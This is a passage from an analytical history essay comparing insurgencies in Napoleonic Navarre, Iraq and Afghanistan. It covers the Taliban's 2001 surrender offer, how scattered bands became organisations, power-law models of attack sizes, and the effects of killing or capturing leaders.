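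In *Flash from the Past*, Gopal reconstructs the letter's contents from interviews in 2010 with former Taliban, Karzai's officials and others. The letter accepted Karzai as leader and acknowledged that the Taliban's Islamic Emirate could not survive. It came from some of Mullah Omar's chief lieutenants, including his aide Tayeb Agha, the interior minister and Mullah Baradar, who later ran the movement's council in Quetta. They told Karzai that Omar had permitted them to surrender. They mainly asked for immunity from arrest, and in return they would stay out of politics. Barnett Rubin, who was working with the UN political team, recalled in Deccan Herald's *Did the war in Afghanistan have to happen* that the Taliban "had no demands, except amnesty".

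The two sides described the deal differently from the start. PBS NewsHour's *Taliban Agrees to Surrender Kandahar* (2001) reported that Karzai was offering amnesty to "the common Taliban", and to Omar only if he clearly denounced terrorism. Abdul Salam Zaeef, the Taliban's former ambassador to Pakistan, said that Omar would keep his life and live "with dignity" under Pashtun protection. *Snatching Defeat from the Jaws of Victory* (Cohen, Preble and Toft, 2023) reports that Zaeef also said the Taliban would give their weapons to tribal elders, not Karzai.

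Under the Pashtun tribal code, a leader who accepts a surrender must guarantee the safety of everyone who disarms, according to HeraldNet's *Taliban gives up, wants to deal*. Mullah Naqibullah, who was to take over Kandahar, was a local commander with old ties to both sides.

This arrangement lasted about two days. On 6 December Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary, told reporters that letting Omar live in dignity in Afghanistan was unacceptable, and that if Afghan allies frustrated American goals, the United States would "prefer to work with other people". On 7 December Gul Agha Sherzai, a warlord with his own American special forces team, drove into Kandahar and occupied the governor's palace. Karzai had asked him to leave the city to Naqibullah, but let Sherzai become governor to avoid a fight between the two militias. Commanders of the Northern Alliance also objected to any deal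 with Omar. By 8 December Karzai was saying that Omar must stand trial.

Accounts differ on how directly Washington intervened. Karzai told two journalists, Gopal and Bette Dam, that Rumsfeld had telephoned and demanded that he withdraw the offer. In a 2021 BBC interview he denied that the Americans had pressed him, and an aide to Rumsfeld says the two men never spoke that autumn. The dispute matters less because Rumsfeld made the same demand in public, and an American officer who was with Karzai says Karzai followed such statements closely. Cohen and colleagues found no evidence that the Pentagon planned Sherzai's move.

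The Americans refused partly because the Taliban had sheltered the organisation that killed nearly 3,000 people three months earlier. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official at the time, told Cohen and colleagues that the administration wanted other governments to see the consequences of harbouring terrorists. An amnesty for Omar would have weakened that warning. The kind of force that would police the country afterwards also mattered. In an October note published by the National Security Archive, Rumsfeld had written that the United States "should not commit to any post-Taliban military involvement". He later resisted a British proposal to enlarge the international force in Kabul to 25,000 and station troops outside the capital. That left American special forces as the only outsiders in Kandahar strong enough to protect a surrendered Taliban commander, and they were offering rewards for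 the capture of Taliban leaders.

### The men who had gone home

Many Taliban submitted anyway. Obaidullah and several others gave themselves up to the Afghan authorities in early 2002. The authorities let them go, which drew American protests. Friendly officials then advised members of the group to leave the country for their safety, and most of them crossed into Pakistan. The former foreign minister, Wakil Ahmed Mutawakil, proposed to the Americans a party of former Taliban allied to Karzai. Vice President Dick Cheney rejected the plan, and the Americans held Mutawakil at Bagram air base until late 2003.

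Those treated worse were mostly mid-level commanders little known outside their districts. Sherzai was conciliatory at first, but his men wanted revenge and money, and his American partners were looking for Taliban. *Unbeatable* describes how bounties led people to denounce neighbours they were feuding with, or men who had done nothing.

Gopal follows the case of Mullah Ahmad Shah, a commander who had surrendered and was living at home in Panjwayi, a district west of Kandahar city. Sherzai's men arrested him for possessing weapons and tortured him in a city prison. Tribal elders who visited found prisoners with swollen feet, who begged the elders to tell the guards to kill them. Ahmad Shah's family bought weapons just to hand them over, and he went free after about three weeks. Sherzai's men arrested him again, and the family sold all its livestock to pay a bribe. The third time, they held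 him for 44 days, until the elders got him out. Ahmad Shah and his brothers then fled to Pakistan, joined the insurgency and came back as fighters. By 2010 he was head of the Taliban's main court in his home area, and four of his brothers were commanders.

Mullah Abdul Razziq Baluch, an imam who had sympathised with the Taliban but accepted the new government, died in the same prison system. Officials showed the elders his bruised body and said he had killed himself.

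Such treatment also influenced people who had not yet suffered it. Akhtar Muhammad Mansur, the Taliban's former minister of civil aviation, had accepted the new government and was living at home in Maiwand district. According to a member of parliament who met him then, Mansur said the government "wouldn't let him live in peace". He left for Pakistan and rejoined the Taliban, which he led from 2015. Elders in Panjwayi estimated that nearly every former mid-level Taliban commander in the district fled abroad in the first years of Sherzai's rule and joined the insurgency.

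The leaders in Pakistan still kept exploring terms. In 2002 almost all the senior leaders, but not Omar, met in Karachi and agreed in principle to find a way to return home and stop fighting. Gopal blames Kabul and Washington for the effort's failure. Cohen and colleagues, in what seems to be an account of the same meeting, report that quarrels among the Taliban also blocked a formal offer. Delegations went to Kabul in 2003 and again in 2004. The Bush administration responded with a list of people Afghan officials were not to contact, and Karzai told the Taliban that the Americans would accept only individual surrenders. Each man therefore had to face the risk of surrendering without the protection of a general settlement.

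### Would an amnesty have prevented the war?

Gopal thinks the war in Kandahar was avoidable. New America's *The Battle for Afghanistan* (2010), which summarizes his longer study of the province, says the Taliban "by and large surrendered to the new government" and went home. It adds that most of them turned to jihad only after a long campaign against them. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to the whole country, citing the anthropologist Thomas Barfield, who believes a formal surrender would have ended the Taliban's claim to be Afghanistan's government.

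Much of the evidence for this comes from interviews conducted years later, and fighters have an obvious motive to say that others drove them to war. Gopal's cases are more persuasive than such general statements because he names people and places and spoke to elders and officials as well as Taliban. His cases come mainly from one province, though the Taliban began there and many of their leaders came from there.

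The historian Carter Malkasian, a former adviser to American commanders, explains the war's outcome differently in *How the Good War Went Bad* (Malkasian, 2020). He argues that the presence of American troops offended Afghan ideas of honour, religion and homeland, which made Taliban fighters readier to die than government soldiers. He cites several surveys of Taliban fighters since 2007 and contrasts them with a 2015 survey of 1,657 police officers, only 11 percent of whom had joined specifically to fight the Taliban. If he is right, many fighters resembled the man in the example who values war above a safe life, and no promise of immunity would have kept them at home.

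This is good evidence about why outnumbered Taliban units so often won. It tells us less about 2002, because the surveys reached only men who had already chosen to fight. Malkasian doesn't use it to dismiss the missed opportunity to include the Taliban in the settlement. He calls their exclusion the Bush administration's first mistake. He leaves open whether the whole movement would have compromised, but thinks enough senior leaders were interested that an agreement could have reduced the later violence.

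Paul D. Miller, who worked on Afghanistan at the National Security Council under Bush, disagrees. In *Roundtable XXIII-44* (O'Connell, Crane and colleagues, 2022), a debate about Malkasian's history of the war, he argues that there was no meaningful opportunity in 2001 and 2002. A few Taliban leaders made tentative approaches, but the Taliban disowned Mutawakil for his moderation and, by Miller's account, in 2012 assassinated a former deputy minister who had taken a seat in the Afghan Senate. Omar was calling for organised resistance by February 2003, before the Americans had a long record of mistakes. Miller also notes that most of the later foot soldiers came from refugee camps in Pakistan rather than from the farms that American troops had raided.

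The point about timing is weaker than it looks, since Sherzai's men were already arresting retired commanders in 2002. The point about recruits is stronger, because an amnesty that kept every commander in Panjwayi at home would not have directly affected the young men in the camps, although it would have left them fewer experienced leaders.

It is also unclear what the offer of December 2001 covered. Dam's research suggests that Omar wanted to fight a guerrilla war and gave way only when his lieutenants refused. He then left, so he may have let others surrender without meaning to do so himself. Naqibullah told a reporter in January 2002 that the promise of safety for Omar had been a trick. In Dawn's *Warlord says Omar escaped trap laid by him*, he claims that he planned to collect the Taliban's weapons, drive into the city and arrest Omar, but found in the morning that everyone had gone.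 By January 2002 Rumsfeld was threatening anyone who had helped Omar, so Naqibullah had good reason to deny that his offer had been sincere. But if Naqibullah was telling the truth, Omar was right not to believe the terms.

Some objections to a deal with the Taliban hold against a share in government but not against an amnesty. Zakheim (2022), in *The Ledger and The American War in Afghanistan*, cites the argument that the American public would never have accepted negotiations with al-Qaeda's hosts so soon after the attacks. He adds that even Lakhdar Brahimi, the UN envoy who ran the Bonn conference and later wished the Taliban had been included, admitted that the conference could not have taken place with them there. Zakheim has a stake in the question, since he was a senior Pentagon official at the time and became the Pentagon's civilian coordinator for Afghanistan in 2002. These were real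 obstacles to giving the Taliban seats at Bonn, but Obaidullah's group had asked only for immunity and had offered to leave politics.

Miller's remaining evidence is that the Taliban rejected a blanket amnesty from the Afghan parliament in 2006. By then they had a refuge in Pakistan and an organisation that was overrunning whole districts, and they had seen for four years what could happen to those who went home. In the terms of the example, fighting had become more attractive and *p* had fallen, so their refusal is poor evidence of how they would have answered in 2002. If Sherzai and the Americans had honoured an amnesty, the insurgency would probably have had fewer experienced commanders and a slower start. It is much harder to believe that this would have prevented the war, with Omar at large and foreign troops still in the country.

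## How scattered bands became organisations

In all three countries, men willing to fight and usable weapons remained after the defeat. At first most of these men belonged to bands of a few dozen. A band that size can ambush a courier, but it cannot last for years unless people outside it supply food, recruits and warnings. It also gains little from neighbouring bands if their leaders distrust each other. The bands that lasted found outside support and worked with other bands, mostly through relationships that predated the war.

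### Horizontal and vertical ties

*Networks of Rebellion* (Staniland 2014) traces the cohesion of insurgent groups to the relationships their founders had before the fighting began. Horizontal ties link organisers in different places, such as officers who served together or clergy who trained at the same school. Vertical ties link organisers to particular communities through family, tribe or parish. Founders rarely have time to build trust from nothing, so they take over an existing network and use it to fight.

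Suppose a commander has lost his camp and most of his men. His vertical ties give him somewhere to hide, people who will feed him and warn him of patrols, and recruits whose families vouch for them. His horizontal ties let him reach commanders elsewhere, ask them for money or weapons, and trust what they tell him about the enemy. A commander without these ties would have to test each of these people at a time when one mistake could mean arrest.

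Staniland sorts groups by the strength of the two kinds of tie and expects each type to have its own troubles:

| Type of group | Ties among organisers | Ties to local communities | Expected weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Strong | Strong | Few, though an overwhelming campaign can still break it |
| Vanguard | Strong | Weak | Leaders and local units fall out |
| Parochial | Weak | Strong | Local commanders feud |
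| Fragmented | Weak | Weak | Splits of every kind |

Some networks suit rebellion better than others. Global Policy's *Book Review* gives bowling leagues as an example of a poor base and dissident student groups as a good one. Money does not replace a network. Several groups in Kashmir received substantial funds and training from Pakistan between 1988 and 2003, but Staniland's *Organizing Insurgency* found that their discipline and internal control varied with the networks they had started from.

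Reviewers admired the book but doubted how much it can predict. In McAllister, Christia and colleagues (2015), *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 16*, Fotini Christia asks how a government could classify a rebel group correctly during a war, when historians need years to do it. Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham thinks "fragmented" describes a group that is collapsing more than a type of group. The reasoning may also be circular, since anyone who knows that a group held together will be inclined to find strong ties in its past. The theory is most convincing where records from before the war show those ties.

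### The juntas and the Division of Navarre

The provincial juntas of 1808 consisted of landowners, senior clergy, magistrates and officers. They already controlled tax offices, church funds and militia lists, so they could raise armies within weeks. Their ties were mainly to their own provinces. The junta of Seville called itself supreme over Spain and the Indies, and juntas competed for British money and withheld troops from one another. In September 1808 their delegates formed the Junta Suprema, but it never appointed a commander-in-chief to coordinate the armies that Napoleon beat that autumn.

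The Junta Suprema could not send an army to Navarre, where the French had held Pamplona since February 1808, but it could confer authority on people there. According to Miranda Rubio's *Otra forma de hacer la guerra en Navarra (1808-1814)*, its secretary commissioned the prior of Ujué, a hill town, to raise men and money. The prior recruited other clergy as informers, with contacts as far away as the French Pyrenees, and chose a young seminarian, Javier Mina, as military chief. In July 1809 Mina met the leaders of several bands in Pamplona, and they agreed to form a single force. He then travelled to Lérida to get a general's written approval, which he showed to the leading guerrilla chiefs before enlisting men. By December he had about 700. Nearly three-quarters of his followers were farmers and artisans, and about 5 percent were foreigners, mostly deserters from the French army.

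Official approval alone did not keep a band together. Andrés Eguaguirre had held a colonel's commission since the summer of 1808 and gathered more than 400 volunteers at Estella. He then went from village to village demanding food, money and valuables. By the end of September he had no more than 200 men, and the authorities in the town of Leiza had reported him to the French.

After the French captured Mina in March 1810, his lieutenants could not agree on a successor and the force broke up. A handful of them met near Lumbier and elected Mina's uncle, Francisco Espoz y Mina, who had few followers and had never held an important post. Within months he had absorbed most of the other bands. Some joined willingly, including more than a hundred men from the Roncal valley under Gregorio Cruchaga. Espoz also seized and executed two rival leaders, Echeverría and Hernández, and took over their men.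 Miranda Rubio remarks that Espoz never adequately explains in his memoirs how he gained control so fast. In September 1810 the Regency, which had replaced the Junta Suprema, made him a colonel and commander of all the guerrillas in Navarre, and his force became the Division of Navarre.

The Division grew from more than 1,000 men in July 1810 to over 5,000 by the following spring and over 9,000 in 1812, though some of these figures come from Espoz, who exaggerated. A private earned 30 reales a month plus rations and a captain 300, so 9,000 privates would have cost 3.24 million reales a year in wages. Espoz claimed to collect up to two million a year from customs posts on the trade with France, enough to cover about 60 percent of those wages. The town of Irún alone paid him about a hundred ounces of gold a month to let its trade pass. He also took the revenues of convents the French had closed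 and fined places that did not cooperate. Murillo el Fruto paid 36,000 reales, a year's wages for a hundred privates, and the valley of Juslapeña paid its fine with 80 pairs of shoes. A finance officer, a treasurer and a commissary managed the money.

Until 1812 most of the Division's weapons were French ones repaired in its own workshops. The workshops moved around the mountain forests, and the French rarely found them. The men often had only one cartridge each for a fight, so they fired a single volley and charged with the bayonet. After a bad defeat at Belorado in November 1810, Espoz introduced regular training.

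Early in 1812 Espoz set up a court to replace the kingdom's old tribunals, with three judges, only one of them a lawyer. Nobles, clergy and mayors brought cases to it. It also punished anyone who broke his blockade of Pamplona. Espoz executed the mayors of two nearby villages for paying French taxes, and other collaborators lost their ears. When the French offered an amnesty in 1811, he threatened to shoot any volunteer who accepted it, and the man's parents or other relatives. Miranda Rubio concludes that the people of Navarre generally supported the guerrillas. Many did, at great risk, but Espoz's penalties make it impossible to say how much of what villages gave him was voluntary. After the war, a significant number of towns petitioned to abolish the court.

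In the spring of 1811, the Division's organisation allowed it to hide from a large French force and still gather for an attack. The French had sent some 14,000 men after Espoz. He scattered his battalions among the Pyrenean valleys and the hills around Estella, and for more than three months they hardly fought. In May his spies reported that a convoy of more than a hundred wagons was leaving Vitoria with a thousand Spanish prisoners, and he reassembled enough of his men to capture it at the pass of Arlabán. Almost 20,000 French troops then came after him, and the Division dispersed again until late July. Each battalion could survive in hiding because it recruited mostly around its officers' homes, but the battalions needed a common commander to bring them back together.

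### The Taliban's network of networks

The founders of the Taliban had studied at related religious schools in Pakistan and fought the Soviet army in the 1980s. Afghan fighters in that war belonged to fronts, and each front's leader distributed foreign supplies to the commanders below him. *Unbeatable*, which applies Staniland's distinction to the Taliban, cites a study that found dozens of Taliban fronts and hundreds of commanders in greater Kandahar alone. Giustozzi (2012), in *The Taliban's Adaptation 2002-11*, calls the movement a "network of networks", each led by its own "warrior mullah". These ties are well documented from before 2001, so the theory has firmer support here than in most cases. The Taliban lost their ministries and tanks when they were defeated, but their commanders still knew the men they had fought beside and where to find them.

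Some Taliban commanders became active again before any central command existed. Jalaluddin Haqqani, a former minister with his own front in the east, had groups operating in Paktia and Khost provinces by late 2002. The Quetta council, formed in March 2003 under Mullah Baradar, appointed shadow governors for Kandahar and Helmand in 2003 and 2004 and for other southern and eastern provinces in 2005. Twelve commissions, for military affairs, finance, health and other fields, served as ministries in exile. The council also began to build up its own trainers and specialists, whom it could send to any province regardless of which front was fighting there.

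By the summer of 2006 the Taliban leadership could gather up to 2,000 men at Pashmul, near Kandahar, for a battle they lost to NATO troops. The US Army estimated that the whole movement had only 3,000 to 4,000 fighters that year. That estimate was probably too low, because the Taliban are unlikely to have had half their fighters in one district. Better counting may therefore explain part of the jump to 16,000 in 2007.

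The Taliban owed many of their local ties to the new government's behaviour. In Sangin, a district of Helmand, the Ishaqzai tribe had held several important posts under the Taliban. President Karzai then gave the governorship and the provincial secret police to men from two rival tribes. These men used their offices to tax and rob the Ishaqzai, many of whom sided with the insurgents. Taliban courts won over others. One elder said these courts could settle a dispute over a jerib of land (a fifth of a hectare) in two or three hours, while in the provincial capital a man would have to sell twenty jeribs to pay the courts.

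Shadow governors often had less power than their titles implied. Villagers in Helmand took their problems to whichever commander had the most men, and some did not know who their Taliban district chief was. Coalition raids drove many governors to Pakistan, where they gave instructions by mobile phone. But the Taliban leadership could still dismiss governors. In 2009 it removed two district governors in Sangin, one for letting fighters attack farmers who had accepted government aid and the other for excessively harsh justice.

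Two more leadership councils broke away from the Quetta council's control. Haqqani's network declared autonomy in August 2007 with a council at Miran Shah, and another group did so in Peshawar in 2009. Both commanded their own fronts directly, but neither openly disputed the Quetta council's primacy or Omar's leadership of the movement.

The split led to more central control. The Peshawar council included defectors from Hezb-i Islami, an Islamist party with a stricter hierarchy. It set up provincial military commissions to plan large operations and settle quarrels between commanders. It also had more money, because aid coming through Pakistan increasingly went to it. Under pressure from Peshawar, the Quetta council began adopting the same system in 2009. Many fighters then had two sets of superiors. One commander said in 2011 that he asked the head of his front before planning an attack on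 a fixed target, but sometimes also received orders from the military commission.

Giustozzi's *Taliban Networks in Afghanistan* (2012) describes how this system coped with a heavy defeat. In 2010 foreign and Afghan troops swept through Zhari, a district west of Kandahar where the Taliban had been holding court openly. The Taliban withdrew most of their full-time fighters but still lost many men and all their permanent bases. By July 2011 they had partly recovered, with mobile courts, an underground organisation in many villages, and commanders whom the leadership moved from unit to unit. Judges and administrators now often came from outside the district, which made them harder to identify but harder for villagers to deal with. Relying on horizontal ties to rebuild had somewhat weakened the Taliban's vertical ones.

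### Iraq's many insurgencies

No single organisation led the Iraqi insurgency. Saddam had recruited many of his officers and intelligence staff from Sunni Arab tribes, especially around Tikrit and in Anbar. When these men lost their posts in May 2003, they usually went home to relatives who would protect them, and they still knew the men they had served with. Early cells often consisted of a few former officers and their relatives. Some grew into larger groups, such as the Islamic Army in Iraq and the 1920 Revolution Brigades, named after a revolt against the British.

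Mosques were among the few institutions still working in Sunni towns after April 2003. They collected money and passed on messages, and foreign troops were reluctant to search them. In 2004 a council under a local preacher, Abdullah al-Janabi, ran Fallujah and coordinated the bands there. The Shia cleric Muqtada al-Sadr had inherited a network of mosques and charities from his father, whom gunmen killed in 1999. His followers took over the largest Shia district of Baghdad within weeks of the city's fall, and he founded a militia, the Mahdi Army, that summer.

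Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a Jordanian jihadist, built a different kind of organisation. It became known as al-Qaeda in Iraq after he pledged loyalty to Osama bin Laden in October 2004. In Staniland's terms it was a vanguard group, with experienced leaders, foreign volunteers and contacts abroad, but weak local roots. It also kept careful accounts. Bahney and colleagues, who studied captured records from Anbar for the RAND Corporation in 2010, found a hierarchy that left many decisions to local units. The Anbar branch raised enough money from theft, extortion and black-market sales to send some to other provinces.

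Al-Qaeda in Iraq tried to build the local ties it lacked. In January 2006 it formed a joint council with several smaller groups, and that October the council's members declared an Islamic State of Iraq under an Iraqi leader. The Islamic Army refused to submit, and in April 2007 it accused al-Qaeda of killing more than 30 of its men. In Anbar, al-Qaeda had also murdered sheikhs and taken over smuggling routes that tribes depended on, and the tribes helped the Americans drive it out. This trouble between al-Qaeda's leaders and local communities is close to what Staniland would expect.

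American prisons created ties that had not existed before the war. Camp Bucca, in the far south of Iraq, held about 20,000 detainees at its peak, and men from different provinces and organisations lived there together for months. A member of Islamic State who used the name Abu Ahmed told the journalist Martin Chulov in 2014 that prisoners wrote each other's details on the elastic of their underwear and got in touch after their release. Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, who later led Islamic State through its recovery, spent most of 2004 in American custody, partly at Bucca. The camp's role is easy to overstate, because most detainees never joined a jihadist group and many of those who did were already committed when they arrived. From 2007 the Americans also tried to separate hardliners from the rest. Still, Bucca shows that an occupier can connect local groups of fighters that had no ties to each other.

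### What local autonomy cost

Giustozzi describes a trade-off between the Taliban's resilience and their efficiency, because a front that could survive alone could also ignore requests for help. In Kajaki, a district of Helmand, an interpreter who monitored Taliban radio traffic for the British heard commanders trying to get one another to do the fighting. The Quetta council offered fronts money to cooperate, but by 2008 it accepted that this was not working. Some of the council's senior members were rivals, notably Baradar and the military commander Mullah Dadullah.

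In Navarre, civilians suffered much of the harm. In 1809 armed men took silver from the church at Etayo, and at Sartaguda they stole six candlesticks and the processional cross. Such thefts also harmed serious guerrillas, because villagers who had suffered from one band had reason to inform on the next. Andrés Ochotorena, a band leader, surrounded a village to catch robbers who had killed a woman nearby. Espoz's customs posts burdened trade, but revenue from them let him take less from villages, and he was strong enough to suppress the bands that robbed villagers.

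### Attack sizes and the merging-groups model

A team led by the physicist Neil Johnson has argued that insurgencies need very little of this kind of organisation. *Common ecology quantifies human insurgency* (Bohorquez, Gourley, Dixon and colleagues, 2009) analysed 54,679 violent events from nine insurgencies, including those in Iraq and Afghanistan, and found that deaths per attack followed a similar pattern across very different wars. In press material carried by Solar Daily (2009), Johnson described an insurgency as a "soup-of-groups, with no permanent network or leaders".

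The pattern is approximately a power law. The probability *p* that an attack kills *x* people is

*p*(*x*) = *C* / *x*^α

where *C* is a constant and the exponent α is near 2.5. An attack that kills 10 people is therefore 10^2.5, or about 316, times as likely as one that kills 100. Large attacks are rare, but much less rare than under many familiar distributions. If deaths per attack followed an exponential distribution with an average of 10, the ratio would be about 8,100.

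*A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) sets out the simplest version of the model and generalises it. A large, fixed number of fighters, *N*, form groups of various sizes. Any two groups may merge, with a probability proportional to the product of their sizes, because that product is the number of possible relationships between their members. Occasionally a group breaks up into individuals. Every group is equally likely to attack, and the number of deaths is proportional to the attacking group's size.

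The distribution of group sizes can be found by balancing the rate at which groups of each size form against the rate at which they disappear. Let *N* be the total number of fighters, *n*₁ the number who are alone, *n*₂ the number of pairs, and *A* a constant for how readily groups merge. Pairs form at the rate *An*₁²/2 and merge into larger groups at the rate 2*An*₂*N*. (Small groups break up too rarely to matter here.) The full solution gives *N* = 2*n*₁, so the two rates are equal when *n*₂ = *n*₁/8. With 2,000 fighters, about 1,000 would be alone, and there would be 125 pairs, about 42 groups of three, about 20 groups of four and a few much larger groups. For large sizes, the number of groups of size *k* falls as 1/*k*^2.5, which matches the pattern in the attacks.

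The exponent has held up fairly well in later data. *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars* by Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018) reports similar patterns across the world's conflicts from 1989 to 2016. *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics* (2023) gives an exponent of 2.54 for Colombia between 1989 and 2018. But individual wars vary a good deal. Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues simulated wars in *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019), and the exponents had a standard deviation of 0.5, similar to what they had found in real wars. An attack is 100 times as likely as one ten times its size if the exponent is 2, and 1,000 times as likely if it is 3.

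Conway (2009), in *On The Ecology of Human Insurgency*, points out that the data come from media reports, which miss failed attacks and probably many attacks in rural Afghanistan. Some databases also combine many separate killings into one entry, such as a month's deliveries to the Baghdad morgue, or record ten deaths when the number is unknown. Spagat and colleagues show that such entries can make a power law appear to fit worse than it does. They do not claim an exact fit, and they say that a fuller version of the model, with two opposing sides, also explains the departures from a power law. That version is more realistic but harder to refute.

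Conway's more serious objection is that the curve does not show how insurgents make decisions. Other processes produce the same curve. In one that Clauset and Wiegel describe, the possible death toll of an attack grows exponentially with planning time, while the chance that the attack happens falls exponentially. This also produces a power law, and the exponent is exactly 2.5 if the chance falls at 1.5 times the rate at which the toll grows. No groups have to merge or split, so a hierarchical army could plan attacks this way.

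The model cannot explain how insurgencies recover, because it holds *N* fixed and so replaces every killed or captured fighter immediately. Clauset and Wiegel also show that the exponent is the same whether groups break up because of internal quarrels or police raids, so an occupier cannot use it to learn which of its methods is working. In the model, half the fighters act alone, which does not resemble the Division of Navarre or a Taliban front. This might describe the parties that form for a particular attack and then disperse, but these can belong to a permanent organisation.

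### Whether they were leaderless

A better test of organisation is whether fighters obey an order to stop. In June 2018 the Taliban leadership declared a three-day truce for Eid. Fighters observed the truce almost everywhere, and many walked unarmed into government-held towns. When Sadr ordered the Mahdi Army to stand down in August 2007, violence involving the militia fell sharply, although some splinter groups fought on. In Spain, Espoz could keep his battalions in hiding for months and then bring them out to attack a single convoy.

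Most of the main organisations in these wars had a central leadership that handed out posts and money, settled disputes and occasionally directed a large operation, but left recruitment and everyday fighting to local commanders. "Leaderless" therefore describes them poorly. It better describes the Sunni insurgency in Iraq as a whole, since nobody could have ordered all its groups to stop, and the Spanish guerrillas taken together. The difference affected how the wars could end. The Americans could sign an agreement with the Taliban in 2020 and expect most of its fighters to follow it, but in Anbar they had to make terms with one tribe after another.

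## What killing or capturing leaders did

If an insurgency has a central leadership, the occupier can bargain with its leaders or try to kill them. In Spain, Iraq and Afghanistan, the occupiers mostly tried to kill or capture the leaders they could find. None of the killings or captures described here ended a war. Some left a movement in disorder for months or years, one probably put a more capable man in charge, and one removed a person who might have helped to end the fighting.

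### Skill, authority and succession

A movement that loses its leader loses his skills, his contacts and his authority, meaning his followers' readiness to obey him even if he tells them to stop fighting. Its members may also compete to replace him.

Losing a leader's skills does the most harm when he hasn't taught them to anyone else. Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, gives the example of the JVP, a communist movement that rose against the Sri Lankan government in 1971 and 1987. Rohana Wijeweera planned its operations, and both times his subordinates failed to carry them out after the authorities caught him. Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, thinks clandestine groups are prone to relying on one man's skills, because written procedures would help the police and a well-trained deputy is a potential rival. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path guerrillas in Peru until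 his capture in 1992, prepared none of his lieutenants to take over. The head of a Taliban front was easier to replace, since many other men had done the same job.

The loss of a leader's authority can help either side. The Angolan rebel leader Jonas Savimbi had stood in the way of a settlement, going back to war in 1992 after losing an election. Government troops killed him on 22 February 2002, and his movement signed a ceasefire six weeks later. Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, was more useful to Turkey alive. After Turkish agents captured him in 1999, he told his fighters from prison to stop fighting and leave Turkey, and most of them held their fire until 2004. A captured leader can do this only if his followers still accept his orders, and the Spanish Cortes had refused to accept Ferdinand's while he was a prisoner.

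While commanders compete to succeed a leader, they weaken the movement by holding back men and money to use against each other. But the winner may control more than the old leader did. He may also have a new reason to keep fighting, because his rivals could denounce him if he offered to negotiate early.

### Mina the Younger

The French nearly succeeded in Navarre when they captured Javier Mina in March 1810 and his force broke up. But by July his uncle, Espoz y Mina, had assembled a larger one.

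The French had therefore gained about four months. Mina's position had rested largely on official approval and the consent of other chiefs, and another man could obtain both. Espoz was willing to kill rivals, which probably brought Navarre under one command sooner than persuasion would have. The later growth of the Division of Navarre shows that the French gained little from capturing Mina. It does not prove that the capture made things worse for them, because Mina might have built as large a force himself.

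### Saddam Hussein and the heads of al-Qaeda in Iraq

American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein near Tikrit on 13 December 2003. For a while this seemed to have made a large difference. American military deaths in Iraq fell from 82 in November to 20 in February 2004. But in April they reached 135, as the Americans fought insurgents in Fallujah and Muqtada al-Sadr's militia. Neither enemy depended on Saddam. The cells in Sunni towns raised their own men and money, and Sadr's followers hated Saddam. Many former officers had once obeyed him, but nobody knows whether they would have stopped fighting if he had ordered it from prison.

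A US air strike killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the founder of al-Qaeda in Iraq, on 7 June 2006. Craig Whiteside argues that this helped the group, and he can think of no clearer example of a killing that backfired (Tankel, Whiteside and colleagues, 2021, *Leadership Targeting*, a set of book reviews). Zarqawi was a controversial foreigner, and the man who replaced him as political leader, Abu Umar al-Baghdadi, was a little-known Iraqi with a bureaucrat's habits. The group also set requirements for future leaders, including religious credentials and descent from the Prophet Muhammad's tribe, so that followers would respect the office whoever held it.

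That verdict depends on the period considered. Zarqawi had joined a council with other groups five months before he died, so part of the change was already under way. The new rules also did not stop Sunni tribes and American troops from driving the group out of most of its territory over the next three years. But the group soon needed a new leader, and the rules gave it an agreed way to choose one.

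On 18 April 2010 American and Iraqi forces killed Abu Umar and his war minister, Abu Ayyub al-Masri. General Odierno, by then the American commander in Iraq, said in June that American and Iraqi forces had killed or captured 34 of their group's top 42 leaders in about three months. University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads* mentions a New York Times article suggesting that killing or capturing leaders might work this time, because research had found small, young groups easiest to weaken and this one was seven years old and shrinking.

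The group named Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi as leader within a month, and four years later his men took Mosul. The forecast was reasonable, since the group stayed weak until the American withdrawal and the Syrian civil war gave it room to recover. The losses of 2010 may well have delayed that recovery, but the group still found a leader its members would accept.

### Baradar, Omar and Mansur

Mullah Baradar had joined in the surrender offer of December 2001. He was running the Taliban's Quetta council when Pakistani agents, with American help, arrested him in Karachi in early 2010. His imprisonment set off a power struggle between his successor, Akhtar Mansur, and the military commander Abdul Qayum Zakir. Giustozzi's later history of the movement, as reviewed in Business Recorder's *The Taliban at War, 2001-2018*, links this struggle to the stagnation of the southern insurgency in the early 2010s.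 The American surge reached the south in the same years, so it is hard to say how much the power struggle contributed.

The arrest may also have deprived the occupiers of a negotiator. Kai Eide, who had just stepped down as the UN's envoy in Kabul, said it cut off his contacts with the Taliban. Baradar probably could not have made peace in 2010, because Omar would have had to agree and Washington was not yet ready to offer much. But by 2018 the Americans needed someone with enough standing to commit the Taliban to a deal, and Pakistan released him at their request. He signed the withdrawal agreement for the Taliban in February 2020.

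Omar's death shows that a leader's authority can outlast him if his death stays secret. He died in April 2013, and for two years Mansur ran the movement in his name. When the news came out in July 2015 and Mansur took Omar's title, some commanders mutinied under Mullah Rasoul. Giustozzi says that Zakir and other rivals backed the mutiny until its money ran out. Business Recorder's reviewer, citing reporting from the time, replies that most of these rivals stayed out, which helped keep the mutiny small. Giustozzi also thinks these quarrels made the Taliban miss a chance to seize the country in 2015. The reviewer doubts this because the United States was still fighting for the government from the air.

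An American drone killed Mansur in Pakistan on 21 May 2016. President Obama said Mansur had refused to engage seriously in peace talks, so the strike was partly an attempt to remove an obstacle to them. Four days later the Taliban named Haibatullah Akhundzada, a religious scholar and one of Mansur's deputies, as his successor. No second mutiny on the scale of 2015 followed, perhaps because much of that dispute had been about Mansur. Akhundzada was still leader when the Taliban entered Kabul in 2021.

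### Raids on commanders in Afghanistan

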